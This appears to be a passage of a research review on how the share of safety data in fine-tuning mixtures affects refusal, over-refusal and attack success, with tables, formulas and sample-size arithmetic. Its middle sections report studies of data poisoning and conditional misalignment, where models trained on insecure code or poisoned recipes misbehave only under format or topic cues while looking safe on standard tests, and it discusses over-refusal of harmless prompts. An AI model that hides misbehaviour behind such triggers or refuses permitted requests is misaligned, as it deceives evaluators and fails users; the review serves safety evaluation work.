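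| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when they made up 1.2% of the data and 26.2% when they made up 9.6%. Cutting the collection from 7.94 million images to 1 million while keeping the unsafe share the same made no significant difference. The smallest collection did worse, which the researchers attribute to its lack of variety.

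The length of training explains part of this result. Every run drew 25.6 million images, whatever the size of the collection, so each unsafe image appeared about 3 times in the run with 7.94 million images and about 26 times in the run with 1 million. When the length of a run is fixed, the share of unsafe data determines how often the model sees it, whereas in a single pass through the data the number of unsafe examples does.

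Souly and colleagues reported in October 2025 that a near-constant number of corrupted documents is enough to plant an unwanted behaviour in a language model, however much other training data there is.

The two results may be compatible. Corrupted documents can teach a response to a cue that appears nowhere else in the data, so the rest of the mixture doesn't counteract it. Refusal is different because general data train the model to answer requests. If this explanation is right, the share of safety data should matter for refusal, and several experiments on language models suggest that it does. In AltTrain, R1-8B gave harmful answers to 4.6% of harmful requests after training on the 500-example set. With a set of 1,000 examples, half of them harmless, the rate was 73.8%. If the smaller set kept the standard proportions, it contained 450 harmful requests and the larger one contained 500, so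 the large difference must come from the other examples in each set. The harmless examples also kept the model's original long reasoning, so their share of tokens was much larger than their share of examples.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues mixed Egida, a safety dataset, with general preference data, which made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pairs. Models trained with any general data had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than those trained on safety data alone, whether the runs were matched on total pairs or on safety pairs. The researchers therefore advise against mixing, but this follows only if ASR is the sole concern. They reported no over-refusal rates for the mixing experiment, and training on safety data alone later sharply raised the refusal rates of two Llama models.

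A developer can test whether the share of safety data or the number of different safety examples matters more with three training runs of equal length. The first uses 300 safety examples and 20,000 general ones, a share of 1.5%. The second keeps the 300 safety examples but cuts the general data to 5,000, for a share of 5.7%. The third uses 1,200 safety examples and 20,000 general ones, also 5.7%. The share matters more if the two runs at 5.7% give similar results, and the number of different examples matters more if the two runs with 300 safety examples do.

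### A zero that hides an effect

A response curve can look flat because the test never triggers the behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn to write insecure code and then misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat data, with the insecure share ranging from 0% to 100%. At every mixture up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned on standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. So 10% harmless data seemed to remove the problem.

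The result changed when the researchers asked the models to write their answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the training data. At 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. At 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. For the same GPT-4o models, the rate stayed at zero on the standard questions but had nearly leveled off by 20% insecure code when they answered in Python strings.

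In a second experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. Models first trained on insecure code still misbehaved on prompts with coding cues, even after further training on 10,000 harmless chat examples.

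Misaligned behaviour can be hidden even when the training data include no harmless examples. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models only on harmful medical advice, with every request asking for an answer inside special tags. The models gave misaligned answers 12% to 23% of the time when a request included that instruction and 0% to 1% of the time when it didn't. The separation was weaker for financial advice, where two of the three models gave misaligned answers more than 13% of the time without the instruction.

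These experiments measure the effects of harmful data, and no one has shown that safety data behave the same way. But they show that a mixture can score zero on a standard test without being safe. So a developer who adapts an assistant to mathematics problems, for example, should also test it on harmful requests written as mathematics problems, at every safety share in the sweep.

### Whether there is a threshold

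None of these sweeps establishes a threshold in refusal as the safety share grows. AltTrain comes closest. It varied the number of harmless examples in the 1,000-example set, and R1-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.6% with none to 4.8% with 100 and 73.8% with 500. AltTrain tested nothing between 100 and 500, so the rate could have jumped at 150 or climbed evenly over that range. R1-7B's rates were 2.3%, 14.3% and 73.4%, which lie close to a straight line.

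Evidence of abrupt changes is stronger for single questions. With GPT-4o, Dubiński and colleagues found that the average rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rate for some individual questions jumped once the share passed a certain level. For others, it peaked at an intermediate share and fell again. They trained six models with different random seeds at 20%, 50% and 90%, and the 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the low point did not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

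A similar pattern could exist for refusals. Because a single token can decide whether a model refuses, a tiny change in probabilities can flip its answer to a request. If 400 requests switch at different safety shares, the average ASR falls gradually even though each request has a threshold. A smooth formula could then predict the average well and still be badly wrong about one kind of request. In the image experiment, the rate of sexual and nude outputs closely followed the share of unsafe images as it rose, but the rates for hate and self-harm did not.

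### Where to place the trials

Evenly spaced trials miss the bend in the curve if it occurs at a small share. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a Hill function to their seven results and found that an unsafe share (h) of 1.2% produced half of the effect, with a steepness (n) of 1.16. The 1.2% figure is rough, because the average result for the model trained without unsafe images ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% depending on the random seed. It also comes from images, so it is useful only as an illustration. With h = 1.2% and n = 1, trials at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% would produce 81%, 89%, 93% and 94% of the full effect. The curve would look flat, and the trials would provide almost no information about where it bends.

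Each additional 20% of the effect takes a larger increase in the safety share. The shares that give 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the effect are h/4, 2h/3, 3h/2 and 4h, or 0.3%, 0.8%, 1.8% and 4.8% in this example. A developer does not know h in advance, so a practical choice is to test 0% and then double the share from 0.25% up to 16%. With 20,000 general examples, the nonzero shares correspond to about 50 to 3,800 safety examples.

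If two neighbouring trials differ by much more than the noise, another trial should be run between them, at the geometric mean of their shares. Between AltTrain's 10% and 50% of harmless examples, this would be about 22%. If the jump stays just as large as trials are placed closer together, and it recurs with other random seeds, a threshold probably explains it. The sweep should also continue past the point where the ASR flattens, because over-refusal in ContraSafe-VL began to fall only after 20,000 examples.

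## Whether losses, small models and short runs predict refusal at full scale

A sweep that repeatedly doubles the safety share from 0.25% to 16%, plus a run without safety data, takes eight training runs. Few developers of large models can afford eight runs at full size. Mixture search saves money by using substitutes, which can include measuring a loss instead of testing behaviour, training for less time, or training a smaller model. The substitutes can give different numbers from the full runs, as long as they rank the mixtures in the same order.

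### Loss as a stand-in for refusal

The average loss on held-out safety data measures how well a model reproduces prewritten refusals, usually to requests much like those in training. Refusing a new jailbreak depends on how far the training carries over to requests with different wording. The loss can therefore keep falling because the model is learning the style of the refusals, while its answers to jailbreaks stay the same.

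Over-refusal depends on the same carry-over. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes it with an approximation for a single training step:

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Training a model to give answer y to request x changes the probability that it gives the same answer to another request x′, roughly in proportion to K, a similarity computed from the model's gradients on the two requests. The researchers measured K on 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless requests that resemble them and 25 ordinary ones. K between the harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes was high at the start and stayed high throughout safety training. A training step that lowers the loss on refusals therefore also makes the model more likely to refuse the lookalikes, an effect that the loss on refusals doesn't measure.

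No published study appears to report how average loss on safety data correlates, across mixtures, with refusal of new harmful requests or with over-refusal. Across the four mixtures that Li, Liu and Xing tested on Llama 3.1-70B, the rank correlation between perplexity on safety data and the safety score was +0.4. If loss were a useful predictor, the correlation would be strongly negative. Four mixtures are too few to prove much, and the safety score did not measure refusal.

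Other studies compare a training signal with behaviour in a single model. Menezes and colleagues tried three times to use DPO to stop their Brazilian-Portuguese models from complying with harmful requests, and each attempt failed. In one attempt, the reward margin, which measures how clearly the model ranks the preferred answer above the other, reached a perfect 1.0, yet the answers the model wrote did not change. This can happen because DPO's loss compares two answers that are already written, and the model's own answer may be neither of them. In the first attempt, the model had generated none of the answers in the pairs.

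Gradients predict refusal somewhat better than that, but still poorly. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) used them to predict how far training would move individual harmless prompts towards refusal. Across three models, the rank correlation between the predicted and observed changes was only 0.24 to 0.37. This matters for FastMix, which sets its mixture weights with the same kind of one-step prediction. A prediction for a whole mixture could be more accurate, though, because averaging over many prompts would cancel some of the errors.

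Loss is more informative when it covers only the refusal itself. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's loss on one fixed refusal sentence fell from 1.19 to 0.26 as its measured refusal rate rose from 6% to 88%. A search could aim for a low value of this loss on harmful requests and a high value on benign counterparts, but it would count safe answers that contain no refusal as failures. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored models for both harmful content and compliance after each epoch of fine-tuning on general instructions. Compliance was generally higher, because the models often gave safe answers without refusing.

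A rising loss is also an unreliable warning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), longer SFT kept improving the models' scores while their validation loss climbed. The models with higher loss then gained less from reinforcement learning, so the loss was a better guide to later improvement than to performance right after SFT. A developer who plans several training stages would have to decide whether the search should predict performance after SFT or the potential for later improvement.

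### Short runs

Developers can also save compute by training each mixture only briefly, but refusal changes during training, and a brief run can miss these changes. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B while it trained on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals, a safety share of 4.8%. The probability of refusing normal prompts, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms, reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

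That figure is the total probability that the model gives to a list of stock refusals, such as "I cannot", not a refusal rate. If the model always picks the most likely token, it can still answer every one of these prompts, but if it samples from its probabilities, up to about one answer in ten could be a refusal. Two developers could therefore test the same brief run and disagree about whether the mixture causes over-refusal, because they generated the answers differently.

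On XSTest, the same model at first answered most of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and refused few of the harmful ones. As training went on, it refused more of both. A pilot run that stopped early would make the mixture look less safe and less prone to over-refusal than it would look later in training.

*Safety for Whom?* found a different result in checkpoints of Qwen3-8B saved after each of 12 epochs. Later checkpoints could refuse fewer harmless prompts while giving more harmful answers, although not every run followed this pattern. The two studies used different benign data and different losses on that data, which may explain the difference. A developer cannot correct for a short pilot by adding a fixed allowance for over-refusal, because longer training could make over-refusal either more or less frequent.

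The comparison between two mixtures can also change during training. When the researchers added general data to a mixture that already contained harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, over-refusal fell further but the rate of harmful answers rose, and these effects appeared at different stages. A pilot that ended between those stages would show only one of the effects.

### Repetition at two run sizes

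A short run can also mislead because it changes how often the model sees each example. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, studied this in pretraining. They mixed WikiText, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles with about 117 million tokens, with a web collection so large that no run repeated any of it. They then searched for the WikiText share that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText, at five run lengths up to 3.74 billion tokens. If T is the number of training tokens, h the share of the small dataset and n its size, the model sees each of its tokens

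T · h / n

times. The table shows the best shares for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. The third column applies the formula to the second.

| Tokens in the run | Best WikiText share | Passes through WikiText | Best share with matched repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 | 15% |
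| 3.74 billion | 15% | 4.8 | 15% |

The best share of WikiText fell from 100% to 15% as the run grew, but the best number of passes over it only rose from two to about five. Two passes fill the shortest run, while five take up a small part of the longest. A developer who copied the share from the shortest run would have trained the full model only on WikiText.

The developer can fix this by shrinking the dataset along with the run. For a run one-sixteenth as long, the developer keeps one-sixteenth of every dataset, so T and n shrink together and the number of passes stays the same at any given share. With this change, the shortest run missed the best share by 10 percentage points instead of 85. Without it, Zhou and colleagues could do about as well by extrapolating from several run lengths, but three lengths used 44% of the tokens of the full run and four used 94%.

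The same arithmetic applies to a small safety dataset. Suppose a developer has 1,600 safety examples and plans a fine-tuning run of 320,000 draws, with a pilot one-sixteenth as long. Both runs have a safety share of 5%.

| Run | Draws | Different safety examples | Safety draws | Times the model sees each one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 320,000 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 10 |
| Pilot with all the safety data | 20,000 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
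| Pilot with matched repetition | 20,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

The pilot with all the safety data makes only 1,000 draws from 1,600 safety examples, so most of them appear once or not at all. It would need a safety share of 80% to show each example ten times, while the full run needs only 5%. If ten repetitions were best, this pilot would lead to choosing a share far too high for the full run. The matched pilot avoids this problem.

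A pilot repeats examples a different number of times than the full run when the developer shortens the run without shrinking the data, or keeps every safety example because there are so few. A developer who plans to train on all the pooled data for three epochs can avoid this by training the pilot on a random sixteenth of the pool, also for three epochs.

Matching leaves only 100 different harmful requests, and this loss of variety matters more for safety data than for encyclopedia articles. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, the attack success rate was 38.7% with 100 random safety examples and 7.1% with 1,000. The matched pilot would probably be much less safe than the full run. It could still rank the mixtures correctly, but only if the loss of variety affected all of them about equally. Zhou and colleagues found that matching failed for a similar reason in their smallest model,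 which had 30 million parameters. That model did best with about 24 passes through WikiText, and the reduced dataset had too little different text to learn from. Its error was 55 points with matching and 25 without.

Their results are also too imprecise for the shares that developers use. They tested shares in steps of 5 points, and the matched pilot chose 5% where 15% was best. That 10-point error is as large as the entire range between no safety data and the 10% that Meta tried for Llama 2-Chat. They judged the mixtures by loss on held-out text, so their results do not show whether matching repetition also makes refusal rates comparable.

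### Small models

In pretraining, small models can help predict how data recipes will rank on large models, but their reliability depends on the learning rate. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) describes more than 20,000 training runs. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models' results on different data recipes was below 0.75. It rose above 0.92 when the small models were trained with very small learning rates. This approach could fail when the aim is to preserve a finished assistant's refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that a lower learning rate erodes safety less, so a pilot with a very small one might show too little damage to reveal which mixture prevents it best.

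Accuracy also depends on what the developer measures. In their pretraining test of merged models, Li and colleagues trained 112 ordinary proxies on 2 billion tokens each and compared their rankings with those of models trained on 50 billion. The rank correlation was 0.85 for mathematics, 0.60 for code and 0.12 for general language understanding. Training each proxy on 12 billion tokens raised these to 0.97, 0.94 and 0.54. A high correlation for one ability therefore does not guarantee a high one for another, and Li and colleagues did not test refusal.

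Fine-tuning leaves less room to shrink the model, because a proxy has to be a pretrained model that can already follow requests. Tan and colleagues used proxies with 1 million parameters for pretraining but one with 1.5 billion for SFT. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the results of the same training subsets on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. It found a rank correlation of 0.82, which it treats as an approximate signal. The study did not measure safety.

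*Discern Truth from Falsehood* compares three models fine-tuned on the mixture of 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals, with and without added XSTest prompts that are harmless but resemble harmful ones. The table shows how many of the 1,319 harmless OR-Bench prompts each model answered, and how many responses to harmful requests were safe.

| Model | OR-Bench answered, without and with lookalikes | Safe responses, without and with lookalikes |
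|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72%, 69% | 72%, 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34%, 53% | 95%, 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59%, 59% | 93%, 91% |

A developer who used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as a proxy would conclude that the lookalikes slightly worsened over-refusal on this test and made the model safer. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they raised the share of prompts answered by 19 points and left safety unchanged. The larger model trained for four epochs and the smaller one for three, so size may not explain the whole difference. Llama 3 8B, which is close in size to the larger Qwen model, gained nothing on OR-Bench. The choice of model family can therefore matter as much as size, as it did in A3, where training settings that worked well for Qwen severely damaged Llama's general abilities.

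Gupta and colleagues trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on jailbreak prompts and benign lookalikes, using either the hardest prompts or random ones. The two choices compared the same way at both sizes on attack success and on refusal of lookalikes, but the order flipped on plain harmless prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 14.3% of them after training on the hardest prompts and 16.7% after random ones, while the 3-billion-parameter model refused 19.0% and 13.7%. These gaps are small, and each result comes from a single run, so part of the reversal could be chance. Only the large effects clearly carried over between the two sizes.

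### How many prompts a comparison needs

Even a full-scale run gives an imprecise answer if the test is small. If a model answers a fraction p of all harmless requests, and a developer tests it on n randomly chosen ones, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 prompts and a compliance rate of 96%, the standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 50), or 2.8 points. That is about as large as the 3-point drop that ReSI's gate allows on panels of 50 prompts. If the original model answers 48 of the 50, a new model has to answer at least 47 to pass. A model whose true rate is still 96% would fail about 14% of the time, and one whose true rate had dropped to 90% would pass about 25% of the time.

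Comparing two mixtures takes more prompts than checking one, because both measurements contain error. Suppose the true attack success rates are p₁ and p₂. The number of prompts each model needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 5% and 8%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,050 prompts per model.

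| True attack success rates | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | about 140 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 5% and 8% | about 1,050 |
| 5% and 6% | about 8,100 |

A test with 400 requests, the size of HarmBench, would detect a difference between rates of 5% and 8% only about 41% of the time. That is enough requests to show that some safety data are better than none, but too few to choose between neighbouring shares once the curve begins to level off.

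Noise in small tests can also look like a curve. Menezes and colleagues varied the share of general data in their safety training from 10% to 60% and found that over-refusal did not change steadily, with a bend at 40% to 50%. They measured each mixture on 34 prompts, so one prompt moved the rate by about 3 points, and at a true rate of 20% the standard error would be about 7 points. For their final comparisons, they expanded the tests from 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts to 218 harmful and 184 harmless, because 16 prompts were too few to distinguish even 94% from 75%.

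Their final comparisons also used a paired test, which needs fewer prompts. Models trained on similar mixtures often fail on the same requests, and those requests don't help show which model is safer. Suppose 4% of harmful requests succeed against both models, 4% only against the second and 1% only against the first. The rates are again 5% and 8%, but a paired test needs only about 430 prompts, the same ones for both models.

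Testing with more prompts does not remove the variation between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmfulness varied across five models fine-tuned in much the same way, and MOSAIC's safety score moved by 0.7 points between runs with identical shares. If the attack success rate varied by 2 points from run to run, the difference measured between one run of each mixture, with 1,050 prompts per run, would have a standard error of about 3 points. That is as large as the true difference between the mixtures, so the developer would have to train each mixture several times.

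### Searching on behaviour directly

Developers who search for a safety share can avoid most of these errors by training the real model on each mixture and measuring its behavior. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* describes such a search, which compared 15 combinations of safety and over-refusal examples by unsafe and over-refusal rates instead of losses. The base model, training settings and validation set were the same for all 15.

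Testing each mixture with a full-scale run is practical when someone adapts a finished assistant. MOSAIC's five runs on an 8-billion-parameter model took about two hours, so a proxy would have saved little time. Proxies would save more when a developer is building an assistant with hundreds of billions of parameters and millions of examples, but no one has checked whether they rank mixtures correctly by refusal at that scale.

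A search over several rounds should restart from the same base model each time. Otherwise the final model reflects the mixtures from every round, not just the last. In *STAR-S* (2026), which teaches models to reason about safety rules, the latest model writes new training data each round, but the next model starts again from the original. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) does the same for agents that use tools.

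The winning mixture also needs a new test, because a search tends to pick mixtures that scored well partly by chance on the test it used. Suppose ten mixtures all have a true attack success rate of 5%, and the developer measures each on 400 prompts. The standard error of each measurement is 1.1 points, and the lowest of the ten results will be about 3.3% on average, so the winner would appear almost 2 points better than it is.

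*The Safety Operator* (2026) found that a model can meet a limit on over-refusal during a search but exceed it on new prompts, although the paper adjusted the model's safety instructions instead of its training data. It selected ten versions that raised over-refusal by no more than 1.5 points on one set of prompts, then tested them again on a separate set, with five repetitions. All ten still lowered the attack success rate, by up to 4.7 points from a baseline of 13.8%. But over-refusal rose by 1.05 to 1.89 points, so at least one version exceeded the 1.5-point limit.
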